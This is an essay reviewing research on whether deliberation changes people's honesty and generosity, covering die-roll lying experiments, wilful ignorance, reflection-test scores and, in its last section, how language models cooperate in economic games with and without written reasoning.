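Dishonesty did not differ significantly between the conditions. The average reports of people who rolled once and people who rolled three times differed by 0.22, less than half of the original 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the averages, of about −0.02 to 0.46. People who saw only meaningless symbols on their later rolls, and so had no higher number from those rolls to report, reported no less than the others. The recording could have deterred some lies, but people who rolled once reported almost the same average as in the original experiment.

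The three-roll group provides a sharper test because chance alone decided who saw a high number on the extra rolls. If such a number works as an excuse, people who saw one should have told bigger lies, but the correlation between the highest extra roll and the size of the lie was only 0.04.

When people could roll freely, those with a low first roll rolled more often, and dishonest participants tended to stop once they had seen a six. People who saw higher numbers on their extra rolls did tell bigger lies (a correlation of 0.36), but they had chosen how often to roll, so the numbers may not have prompted the lies. Ay and colleagues infer that people inclined to lie look for a number to support the lie. In the one-roll condition, participants could keep rolling after they had reported, and those who had lied rolled more often. Haidt would expect people to choose first and look for support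 afterwards, as the liars seem to have done here, although they may just have been curious about what else they could have rolled.

Most of the liars reported a six, no matter how low their first roll was. This fits poorly with the self-concept theory, under which we would expect many people to cheat only a little.

### Choosing not to know

A person can also avoid guilt by not finding out whether a choice hurts anyone. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) studied this in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* with a version of the dictator game. Option A paid the dictator $6, and option B paid the dictator $5. The recipient's payoffs followed one of two patterns with equal probability.

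| Option | Dictator gets | Recipient gets if their interests conflict | Recipient gets if their interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

The dictator could find out which pattern applied by clicking a button, at no cost. Someone who cares about the recipient should always click, since the pattern determines which option is kinder. But a dictator who doesn't click can take the $6 and hope that it was best for both. Dana and colleagues call this freedom moral wiggle room. In their experiment, 44% of dictators never looked, and dictators were significantly less generous than in a version that showed everyone the conflict from the start.

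This result has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment that shares the original paper's title, confirmed it in a double-blind design, which suggests that people aren't only trying to impress the experimenter. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, found that 45% of the 3,332 participants in 14 published studies stayed ignorant, though the rate ranged from 16% to 73%.

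The largest meta-analysis, *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. It found that 40% avoided information they could easily have had, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information. This drop is better evidence of excuse-making than the avoidance rate, because a purely selfish person also has no reason to look. If the people who look behave as they would have anyway, the whole drop comes from the 40% who don't, and giving them the information would have raised their rate of altruistic choices by about 39 percentage points.

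Not all of this ignorance is strategic. Grossman and Hua report that inattention, limited working memory or short-sighted reasoning may account for a sizeable part of it. In an earlier experiment by Grossman, ignorance was highest when people stayed uninformed unless they clicked, lower when they had to choose whether to look, and lowest when they would see the payoffs unless they declined. Inattention and the wish for an excuse could each explain this pattern, since having to choose draws attention to the button and also makes ignorance harder to excuse. But people readily overcame the default when ignorance no longer excused a selfish choice, which inattention alone would not predict. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, describe their experiment as the first direct test of whether concern for one's image is the motive, 14 years after the original study.

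A few people instead use ignorance to stay generous. They avoid learning what it would cost them so they won't be tempted to back out. Grossman and Hua describe this as rare and easily disrupted.

Wilful ignorance may not involve much deliberation. A dictator who doesn't click has less to think about than one who does, and she may decide in a second or two not to look. The excuse may work because it lets her stop thinking before she considers who gets hurt.

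### Risk as a reason not to give

Donors tend to give less when a donation may have no effect, which can be sensible because a risky donation does less good on average. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, separated this caution from excuse-making by asking people to evaluate risky payments both for themselves and for a charity.

When a decision involved no conflict between the participant's interests and the charity's, such as a choice between a certain payment to the charity and a gamble that also paid the charity, people treated risk to the charity much like risk to themselves. When a decision set money for the participant against money for the charity, people became more averse to gambles that would pay the charity and less averse to gambles that would pay themselves. Both changes favoured keeping the money. Ordinary dislike of risk can't explain them, because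 the gambles were no riskier.

In a later experiment, Villeval and her co-authors found that people used unknown odds as an excuse not to donate about as much as they used known odds. They used this excuse more when the cost of the donation was unclear than when its benefit was.

These experiments come closer than the die-roll studies to showing that people reason their way to excuses, because people have to weigh a gamble before they can exaggerate its faults. But none of the experiments varied how long participants thought, so it is unclear whether a person works out the excuse step by step or the gamble looks worse to her as soon as her own money is at stake.

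### Varying time and the excuse together

In *I'm in a hurry, I don't want to know!*, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2022) varied both time pressure and whether students could avoid learning how their choice affected someone else. Students in Heidelberg and Hamburg chose either €8 for themselves and €2 for another student, or €5 for each. For some, question marks hid the other student's payoffs until they clicked a button, and the instructions said only that each hidden amount was €2 or €5. Others saw all the payoffs immediately, so they could not use ignorance as an excuse. Within each version, some students had unlimited time and others had to decide within a few seconds or lose €1.

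| Other student's payoffs | Time limit | Number of people | Looked at the payoffs | Took the €8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | None | 76 | 58% | 66% |
| Hidden | 8 seconds | 136 | 26% | 87% |
| Visible | None | 78 | – | 53% |
| Visible | 5 seconds | 112 | – | 59% |

Hiding the payoffs raised selfish choices by 13 percentage points when students had unlimited time and by 28 when they were under time pressure. The hurried students were also more likely to stay ignorant, and more than nine in ten of those who did took the €8. If people needed time to construct the excuse, the hurried students should have used it less.

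Jarke-Neuert and Lohse had predicted this result, but they expected students to use the deadline as an excuse by telling themselves they had no time to look. To test this explanation, they ran a follow-up in which the question marks hid the student's own payoffs instead. Not looking was now morally unproblematic and needed no excuse, yet students still looked less often under time pressure. They concluded instead that people in a hurry avoid information so that they can decide quickly, without resolving a conflict between their own interest and someone else's.

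The extra click explains little of this, since the most common time hurried students took to click was about two seconds. Reading and weighing the new numbers took longer. Grossman and Hua suggest that people under time pressure fall back on the default, which in this game is not to look.

The experiment compares hurried students with students deciding at their usual pace. Across both versions, the typical decision took 7 seconds with a time limit and 13 without one. Hurrying people clearly doesn't stop them from using this kind of excuse, but the experiment doesn't show what they would do with ten minutes to decide. They might look at the payoffs and then find a subtler reason to keep the money. The excuse was also ready-made, whereas Kunda's theory is mostly about reasons people have to construct.

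Shalvi's team proposed in 2012 that people with time to think lie only when they have an excuse, but their finding that time pressure increases lying did not replicate. Capraro cites a study in which people whose self-control had been worn down were more likely to leave a room before the set end time. This would count against the idea that excuses take effort, since tired people should then make fewer of them. But this evidence is also weak, because the study relies on the disputed method of ego depletion.

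Research on calculative thinking also supports the idea that deliberation can do harm. In *The Ethical Dangers of Deliberative Decision Making* (2011), Chen-Bo Zhong reported that people deceived others more often in a one-shot game if they had first solved maths problems, or if the instructions called the choice a decision instead of an intuitive reaction. In another of his experiments, people who thought systematically about a donation gave less than people who relied on their feelings. In 2014 Long Wang, Zhong and Keith Murnighan reported that people who had just done calculations kept more in a dictator game and lied more in a modified ultimatum game. A different experimenter ran the games in a separate room, so participants were less likely to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

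None of these experiments varied whether participants had an excuse. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who are calculating overlook the moral side of a choice. If so, they have no guilt to explain away and don't need an excuse. Their result would also fit the finding by Philippsen and colleagues that people cooperate less when they consider profit than when they consider fairness. But Fromell and her co-authors pooled 60 dictator-game experiments and found no reliable effect of deliberation on giving, so any effect of calculation probably comes from the kind of thinking rather than the amount.

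### Having to explain a choice to others

A person who gains from a choice may accept a reason for it that would not satisfy anyone else. Haidt thought that reasoning changes moral judgements mainly in conversation, when other people raise points that a person would not look for alone. In one large experiment, having to explain their answers also raised people's scores on reflection puzzles.

Whether deliberation improves a choice seems to depend on the audience. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think more self-critically when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know and who cares about how they reached the decision. People tend to adopt the audience's opinion if they know it, and to defend what they did if they have already committed themselves. Much of the research in the review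 concerned biased or inaccurate judgements, so it is only indirect evidence about selfishness.

The wilful-ignorance experiments show similar limits. According to Grossman and Hua, third parties who may reveal the consequences or punish a selfish choice can change how many people avoid information, but they do not always deter avoidance. Observers can also make the problem worse if they accept ignorance as an excuse, because a person who expects to explain her choice then has another reason to avoid the information. In an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber, people who had stayed ignorant received less blame than people who had knowingly caused the same harm.

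Moral pressure could backfire in the same way. Vu argues that strongly moralistic language threatens people's self-image and so encourages them to avoid information. She recommends making the ethical option the default instead. She says this idea still needs systematic testing.

### How reliable is the research on dishonesty?

Mazar, Amir and Ariely supported the self-concept theory with an experiment in which people reported how many number puzzles they had solved and could exaggerate. Beforehand, some recalled the Ten Commandments and others ten books they had read in high school. Those who recalled the commandments claimed 1.45 fewer puzzles, apparently because the reminder made cheating harder to reconcile with a good self-image.

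*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) presented 25 direct replications with 5,786 participants. The main analysis used 19 of them, with 4,674 people. Those who recalled the Ten Commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more puzzles than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.31. The data therefore rule out a reduction of more than about a tenth of a puzzle. This leaves the claim that the moral reminder reduces cheating without support, but it doesn't refute the wider theory, because recalling the commandments may not have made people think about honesty.

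Journals have also retracted three papers on dishonesty and related topics. *PNAS* retracted one by Shu and colleagues in 2021, after the research blog Data Colada presented evidence of fabricated data in one of the paper's experiments. The paper had reported that people give more honest information when they sign a form at the beginning instead of the end. A team that included Shu had already found in 2020 that signing first made no such difference. *Psychological Science* retracted the other two in 2023, one linking dishonesty to creativity and the other linking inauthenticity to feelings of immorality. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) records both of these retractions in its references. None of the three papers was about thinking time, wilful ignorance or extra die rolls, so discarding them removes no evidence on whether deliberation supplies excuses.

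Bartoš also collected 286 test results from across the literature, drawn from 99 articles published before 2019, and looked at how far the significant ones cleared the usual threshold. Studies with large samples and real effects often clear it by a wide margin. Here, many results were just above it and far fewer than expected were just below, which suggests that researchers or journals had left out results that missed the threshold.

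From this pattern, Bartoš estimated that 38% of the significant results (95% interval 26% to 49%) would be significant again if someone repeated the studies exactly. About 69% of the published tests were significant, but he estimated that only 8.2% would be significant among all tests run, including unpublished ones.

The second estimate puts an upper limit on the share of significant findings that could be false. Suppose researchers ran 1,000 tests and 82 were significant. In the worst case, 966 of the tests were for effects that don't exist, and 5% of those, or about 48, were significant by chance. The other 34 were for real effects, and all were significant. Then 48 of the 82 significant findings, or 59%, would be false. That isn't the most likely share, and the estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from 22% to 100%.

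In 11 of the 61 articles with more than one test, the results were more alike than chance should allow, compared with about three articles expected if nothing were wrong. Bartoš coded all the results himself, but his conclusions barely changed when he replaced a quarter of the results with simulated ones from sound studies. His figures describe the literature as a whole, so they can't show which findings are false. He suggests giving more weight to large samples, very small *p*-values and studies whose plans a journal reviewed in advance.

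By those standards, the evidence that extra die rolls serve as an excuse is weak. The original difference shrank by more than half in a much larger sample. Among people who had to roll three times, the numbers they saw on the extra rolls were almost unrelated to the size of the lie. It may still be true that people consider it less of a lie to report a number they have seen, since they can find a lie more forgivable without telling it more often.

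The evidence for wilful ignorance is much stronger. Bartoš's sample came from research on lying and did not cover wilful ignorance, which several independent teams have reproduced with different participants and procedures. Grossman and Hua list exceptions, including null results in Norwegian samples, in some donation experiments and in games built on trust. Later work on unknown odds also supports Exley's finding about risk. But these experiments show that people use an excuse when one is available. Few studies have directly tested whether people find more excuses when they think for longer, and in the clearest of these, people relied on ignorance more when they were rushed.

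## Do people who score high on reflection tests behave better?

Researchers use time limits and writing prompts to try to change how much people think about a single decision. They can also give people the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, and check whether high scorers behave differently.

### What does a score measure?

In one of the three original problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People are tempted to answer that the ball costs ten cents. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, so 2*x* + 1 = 1.10 and the ball costs five cents. The algebra is easy, but people have little reason to do it unless they doubt their first answer. In another problem, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets. The tempting answer is 100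 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the right answer is 5 minutes. The score is the number of correct answers, and newer versions of the test have seven or eight problems.

A low score on a reflection test could mean that the person didn't stop to check their answers or that they are bad at maths. Attali and Bar-Hillel (2020), in *The false allure of fast lures*, argued that the test was just a maths test. They then worked with Frederick and others to settle the question. Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, gave 4,407 people eight reflection problems and eight ordinary maths problems of similar difficulty. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. The maths test better predicted arithmetic skill, but the reflection test better predicted everything else measured, including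 answers to trick questions that needed no maths.

Meyer and colleagues also showed people which problems they got wrong and let them try again, which raised the average score from 2.7 to 3.9 out of 8. The corrected scores resembled maths scores more closely and were worse at predicting answers to the trick questions. This suggests that the original scores partly measure whether people check their answers without being prompted. The study measured beliefs, reasoning and choices about risk and delay, so it doesn't show that this part of the score predicts moral behaviour.

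Other things affect scores too. *Mathematical anxiety is linked to reduced cognitive reflection* reports lower scores among people who are anxious about maths. *Cognitive Reflection Test* (Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei, 2015), a review of 118 studies with 44,558 participants, found that women scored lower on average and that people did worse when they took the test at the end of an experiment. The original problems are so well known that some people remember the answers. This is a particular problem for research on cooperation, because people who have taken part in many experiments may both know the answers and have learned that contributing loses money.

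### Helping when it costs nothing

Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González (2015), in *The cognitive basis of social behavior*, asked 150 students in the United States and 158 in Spain to choose between pairs of payments to themselves and an anonymous partner. One option always paid both people the same amount, $2 each in the United States and €10 each in Spain. The table shows how many students chose the unequal option, with each group split at its median score on a seven-problem reflection test.

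| Country | Unequal option (self / other) | Low scorers who chose it | High scorers who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $2 / $4 | 42% | Nearly 80% |
| United States | $3 / $5 | 58% | Over 80% |
| Spain | €10 / €18 | 48% | 68% |
| Spain | €11 / €19 | 61% | 79% |
| Spain | €12 / €4 | 55% | 60% |
| Spain | €8 / €16 | 16% | 15% |

In the first four rows, high scorers were much more likely to choose the unequal option, which gave the partner more and cost the chooser nothing. In the second row, 42% of low scorers gave up a dollar, which kept their partner from getting $5. They may have valued equality or disliked being behind. High scorers were also less likely to lower a partner's payment from $2 to $1 when they gained nothing by it.

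In the last two rows, people chose whether to give up €2 so that their partner got €6 more, and high and low scorers behaved about the same. Corgnet and colleagues call the typical high scorer mildly altruistic, meaning willing to help when it costs little or nothing. They also measured general intelligence in the American sample, using a pattern-matching test. Reflection scores still predicted the free help when they controlled for intelligence, but intelligence no longer predicted it when they controlled for reflection.

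Ponti and Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Social preferences and cognitive reflection*, found a similar split among students in Rome, who each made 24 choices as dictators. They compared 40 reflective students, who had solved at least two of the three original problems, with 49 impulsive ones, who had given at least two of the tempting answers. When giving cost the dictator money, reflective students gave 7.9% of what they could have given and impulsive students gave 11.5%. When giving was free, reflective students gave 74% and impulsive students 64%. Using only the ordinary dictator game, in which giving costs the dictator money, would therefore have made the reflective students look less generous overall.

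The two-country experiment by Capraro and colleagues, whose time limits were described earlier, also included 192 people who took the reflection test and chose without a time limit. High scorers were more likely to favour the larger total (*p* < 0.01) and less likely to count as egalitarian or spiteful. They were also somewhat more likely to maximise their own earnings, but the evidence for this was weak (*p* = 0.07). Most of these links remained after the researchers took numerical skill into account.

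Having to wait had a similar effect in the same experiment. Because people were randomly assigned to hurry or wait, differences in education or ability are ruled out as an explanation for that result. But carelessness could partly explain both results, because people who click without reading, whether from hurry or habit, are less likely to make a consistent series of efficient choices.

Low scorers in the study by Corgnet and colleagues split almost evenly over whether to give a partner more money at no cost to themselves, as they would have by clicking at random. But carelessness can't explain all their choices, because they clearly avoided lowering a partner's payment when they gained nothing from it, and random clicking would have lowered it half the time.

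### Low scorers who think giving pays

Misunderstanding is a bigger problem in public goods games, where people have to work out the payoffs themselves. In the game where four players have $4 each and the experimenter doubles the pot, a low scorer may contribute to make money, thinking he will personally get back $8 for his $4. Because the experimenter sees only the contribution, this mistake looks like kindness.

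Suppose 40 out of 100 low scorers make this mistake and all of them contribute, while half of the other 60 contribute because they want to help. Their contribution rate is 70%. If only 10 out of 100 high scorers make the mistake and half of the other 90 contribute, their rate is 55%. Reflection seems to lower cooperation by 15 percentage points, even though people who understand the game are equally willing to help in both groups.

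Measuring intelligence or numerical skill only partly solves this problem, because clever people can misread the rules too. It would be better to check whether the same people also contribute when their partners are computers, as Goeschl and Lohse did in their study of time pressure.

Pancotto and Righi (2021), in *Reflectivity relates differently to pro sociality in naïve and strategic subjects*, came closer to separating reflection from understanding. They recruited adults from the general population in northern Italy and measured strategic reasoning with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins. Even if everyone picks 100, the target is only 67, so guesses above 67 make little sense. Players who expect others to realise this should go lower still. The researchers classified players as strategic or naïve based on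 their guesses and written explanations.

Participants then chose how to divide 96 points among four people. The most selfish option gave the chooser 30 points and the two poorest players 9 and 6. The most equal option gave the chooser 24 and the two poorest 18 and 12. Participants picked the most equal option in 59% of the 176 choices and the most selfish in 22%.

Strategic people were more prosocial overall, but those with higher reflection scores made less prosocial choices. Pancotto and Righi did not find this among naïve people, whom they describe as selfish by intuition. Confusion is unlikely to explain the result among strategic people, because they had shown in the guessing game that they could reason about a game, and they could see every payoff on the screen. But the guessing game measures how well people anticipate others, not how well they understand a public goods game. The total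 was also fixed, so reflective people could not show whether they preferred a larger one. Those who took 30 points may have cared less about equality or more about themselves.

Earlier research has also found both positive and negative correlations between reflection scores and prosocial behaviour. Mixed motives may partly explain the inconsistency. Capraro and colleagues point out that someone may contribute because she expects others to contribute and wants to match them, rather than to increase the group's total.

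The Spanish choices suggest that high and low scorers who understand the public goods game would contribute about equally. In that four-player game, the other players together gain three times what contributing costs the giver. The Spanish students faced the same ratio when they could give up €2 so that a partner got €6 more, and reflection scores made no clear difference there. The prediction is rough, because the Spanish students didn't have to guess what anyone else would do.

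### Are high scorers more honest?

In *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth* (Ruffle and Tobol, 2016), 427 Israeli soldiers rolled a die in private and could leave their base half an hour earlier for each point they reported. Soldiers with an army entrance score of 52 or more, high enough to qualify for officer training, reported an average of 3.5, the average expected from honest reports. Those with lower scores reported an average of 4.21. But the entrance score also depends on schooling and, for men, on an interview designed partly to detect dishonesty, so it is a poor measure of reflection.

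The researchers therefore repeated the task with 156 civilians at a Jerusalem shopping centre, who earned 10 shekels per point and took the three-problem reflection test.

| Correct answers | Number of people | Reported a six | Reported a one, two or three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 41.5% | 14.7% |
| 1 | 49 | 18.4% | 22.4% |
| 2 | 40 | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| 3 | 26 | 7.7% | 53.9% |
| Expected from honest reports | | 16.7% | 50.0% |

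People who solved no problems claimed far too many sixes. Those who solved one or two reported about the right number of sixes but too few low numbers, so some probably claimed a four or five instead. The reports of the 26 people with perfect scores are consistent with honesty. Only two reported a six, which chance could easily explain.

Reflection may not be the cause of this pattern. People with high reflection scores also did better on a test of general reasoning, which independently predicted honesty (*p* < 0.001). After controlling for general reasoning, each additional correct answer on the reflection test was associated with a report 0.29 points lower (*p* = 0.047). When the researchers also controlled for education, income and other characteristics, the evidence for this association was slightly weaker (*p* = 0.064).

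Ruffle and Tobol suggest that people with high scores think through the less obvious consequences of cheating, such as having to see themselves as cheats. They also mention that high scorers may suspect a hidden camera. If that is why they cheat less, they are more cautious than others but no more honest.

Other studies had different results. Toke Fosgaard and colleagues reported in 2013 that people with higher reflection scores were more likely to cheat, and Francesca Gino and Dan Ariely found no significant relationship in 2012. Ruffle and Tobol offer a possible explanation. In a die-roll task, everyone can see how to gain by lying, but it takes thought to see the drawbacks. Where the opportunity to cheat is harder to spot, reflective people may be more likely to find it. This fits the experiment in Munich, where students who had a minute to think were more likely to notice that they could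 lie.

### A stable habit and a few extra seconds

The evidence on honesty conflicts with the time-pressure experiments. If reflection itself made people report their die rolls honestly, rushing them should increase cheating, but the two large replications of the single-roll experiment found no increase. The high-scoring civilians may therefore have been more honest because of their general ability, their background or their fear of detection.

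Reflection may also work too slowly for a time limit to affect it. A reflective person may have decided years ago that she doesn't cheat, and may now tell the truth without thinking about it. Rushing her would change nothing, even though earlier reflection made her honest. Reflection scores could therefore be related to honesty through long-term thinking that an experiment lasting a few minutes can't reproduce. But we can't tell from the scores whether the reflectiveness or the honesty came first, or whether something else, such as a good education, caused both.

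Studies of reflection test scores and experiments that manipulate deliberation roughly agree about giving that costs the giver money. Reflective students in Rome gave slightly less than impulsive ones, while *Altruism, fast and slow* found almost no average effect of promoting intuition in dictator games. The two kinds of evidence agree most clearly on choices between equal shares and a larger total, where high scorers and people who had to wait both tended to prefer the larger total. High scorers are more willing to let someone else end up with more money than they do when it costs them nothing, but they aren't more willing to give up money for it.

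## Do language models behave better or worse when they reason first?

Experimenters can make a person wait ten seconds before answering, but the person may not spend them thinking. With a language model, researchers can control how much reasoning it writes before it answers, and they can ask it the same question hundreds of times without it remembering its earlier answers. This makes it easy to repeat the human experiments with models. Some compare ordinary models with reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before answering. Others switch reasoning on and off in a single model. In several of these experiments, reasoning reduced cooperation, but in the main study of honesty it made models more honest.

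### Cooperation in one-shot games

Li and Shirado (2025) took the title and game for *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* from the 2012 human experiments on fast cooperation. OpenAI's GPT-4o played a four-player public goods game in which the pot was doubled, and had to either keep all 100 of its points or contribute them all.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado then made it list a fixed number of reasoning steps before choosing. Cooperation fell by about 60% with five or six steps and did not recover with more. With 15 steps, GPT-4o contributed in 33% of trials. In another condition, they told it to reflect on its first answer, consider the outcomes and answer again, which lowered cooperation by 57.7%.

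Reasoning did more than make the choices erratic, since random choices would have produced about 50% cooperation. But the instructions may also have influenced the choices. Asking a model to reconsider can suggest that its first answer was wrong, as it can with people. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the rules contained no instruction to maximise its points.

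Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials for each game.

| Model without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given as dictator | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
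| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 41.0% → 32.1% | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

All four reasoning versions gave less in the dictator game. Results varied much more in the other two games. DeepSeek V3 mostly defected even without reasoning, so not every model was generous by default. Claude kept cooperating almost every time.

The Claude pair is also the only one that compares a single model with its reasoning switched on and off. The other pairs each compare two separate models, which Li and Shirado assume share similar foundations because their developers released them close together, so some of the very large drops could come from other differences in training. Those differences can't be the whole explanation, because prompting GPT-4o to reason also cut its cooperation sharply.

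Another weakness is that the cooperative choice was always labelled Option A and always came first. A model that favoured a label or a position would have looked generous or selfish because of that bias alone. GPT-4o did not simply pick Option A, though. In one of the punishment games, it chose Option A, which meant paying to punish, only 13 times in 100.

Results were less consistent in the three punishment games. In one, a partner had failed to return the model's generosity. In another, the model had watched one player take points from another. In both, the model could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. In the third, an ultimatum game, the model stated the lowest offer it would accept.

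OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts. When a third player was the victim, GPT-4o punished in 98 trials and o1 in 59. DeepSeek's and Claude's reasoning versions punished less when they had been cheated themselves but more on behalf of a third player, and they set higher minimum offers in the ultimatum game. The lowest offer DeepSeek V3 would accept averaged 10% of the money, compared with about 22% for R1. If reasoning simply led models to maximise their own points, all of them should have accepted lower offers and stopped giving up points to punish.

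### Groups that play for several rounds

Li and Shirado next put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four that played the public goods game for ten rounds, without telling the models how many rounds there would be. All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating at a very high rate, whereas all-o1 groups cooperated only about 20% of the time. The GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points and the o1 groups 740. These figures appear to be each group's gain over what it would have had if every member had kept all their points, because full cooperation would add 400 points a round, or 4,000 in total.

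In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. Their contributions then converged over time, as GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed more. In groups with two of each model, the cooperation rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%. A reasoning model can therefore earn more than its partners while leaving the whole group worse off.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a longer game of 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and decided how much to contribute to that group's pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group's members. In one group, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or deduct three.

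| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Contributed 5 or less | Joined the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.71 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.88 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.57 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
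| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The four ordinary models contributed more than all the reasoning models, and Llama slightly exceeded the 18.3 tokens that people contributed in the experiment the game was based on. The reasoning models failed in different ways. Contributions by o1-mini collapsed over time, and in one explanation it wrote that free-riding was the best way to maximise its gain. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed roughly the same amount whatever happened. Cooperation rose and fell for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort.

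The three o3-mini rows vary the amount of reasoning within one model, and they don't fit the paper's title, because average contributions rose with reasoning effort. But free-riding was also most common at high effort, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at that setting, compared with five at each of the other two. In that run, the copies earned an average of 36.95 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Only punishment could have reduced the average below 40, because contributions increase total earnings and rewards leave them unchanged.

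The researchers asked every model to justify its decisions and used GPT-4o to classify the justifications. Groups whose cooperation grew were 63 percentage points more likely to use cooperative arguments than groups whose cooperation collapsed. The models' justifications therefore matched their choices but may not have caused them, since a model can write a justification for a choice it would have made anyway.

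### One model with reasoning on and off

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off avoids most differences in training. Affonso (2026) reports two such comparisons in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models and 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, and most of those last ten rounds. The table shows these comparisons alongside the two from Li and Shirado.

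| Source | Model | Games | Cooperation without reasoning | Cooperation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Shirado | GPT-4o, 15 prompted steps | One-shot public goods | 96% | 33% |
| Li and Shirado | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | One-shot public goods | 99% | 93% |
| Affonso | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ten cooperation games | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Affonso | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ten cooperation games | 28.5% | 26.5% |

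Three of the four differences are small. DeepSeek's R1 cooperated in 36.6% of Affonso's rounds and V3 in 31.0%, which reverses their order in Li and Shirado's one-shot prisoner's dilemma and public goods game, where R1 never cooperated. One reason may be that R1 cooperated more often after an opponent had defected (22.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% for V3).

The small differences could understate the effect of reasoning, because Affonso's models wrote visible text while they decided, even with their thinking mode off. Switching it on therefore added to existing reasoning, whereas Li and Shirado compared 15 steps with a direct answer. If most of the effect comes from the first few sentences of reasoning, as GPT-4o's early drop suggests, Affonso's comparison would miss much of it.

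Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and these gaps between models were far larger than any effect of thinking mode. According to Affonso, a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its reasoning ability does. That comparison is shaky, because the study lists Gemini 3 Pro as a model without thinking, while other researchers class Gemini 3 as a reasoning model. The differences between developers are hard to dismiss, but they aren't stable, since OpenAI's small models became less cooperative from one generation to the next and Google's became more cooperative.

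In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect of written reasoning in much longer games. Copies of a model played one another for up to 500 rounds, and each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another. The researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see, and in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined as that number grew. For instance, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but 20.6% when it could see 80.

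When the researchers stopped the models from writing out their reasoning, cooperation often declined less. The prompt told the models to aim for long-term rewards, and because the game was almost certain to continue, steady cooperation would usually earn each player more than a cycle of retaliation. The models that reasoned about a long record of grievances often served their own interests less well and also cooperated less, which doesn't quite fit the "calculated greed" of Li and Shirado's title.

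### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models tested in the 2025 experiments. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares older models without built-in reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). Each model played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner that was either generous or exploitative.

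The newer models cooperated no less than the older ones. Their averages ranged from 52.3% for Gemini 3 to 56.7% for Claude, while the older generation's ranged from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 56.8% for Claude. OpenAI's reasoning model, GPT-5.2, averaged 54.4%, so it was more cooperative here than GPT-4o, which had seemed so generous in one-shot games. The newer models were also highly selective, cooperating 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with exploitative ones.

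Such selectivity may be self-interest, because cooperating with a generous partner benefits the model as long as the game continues. The last round is a better test, since the partner can no longer respond. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended on the partner's facial expressions. So reasoning doesn't always lead a model to exploit its partner at the end, and a model can do so without reasoning. In Affonso's games, cooperation by GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, fell from 47.1% in the ninth round to 1.5% in the tenth.

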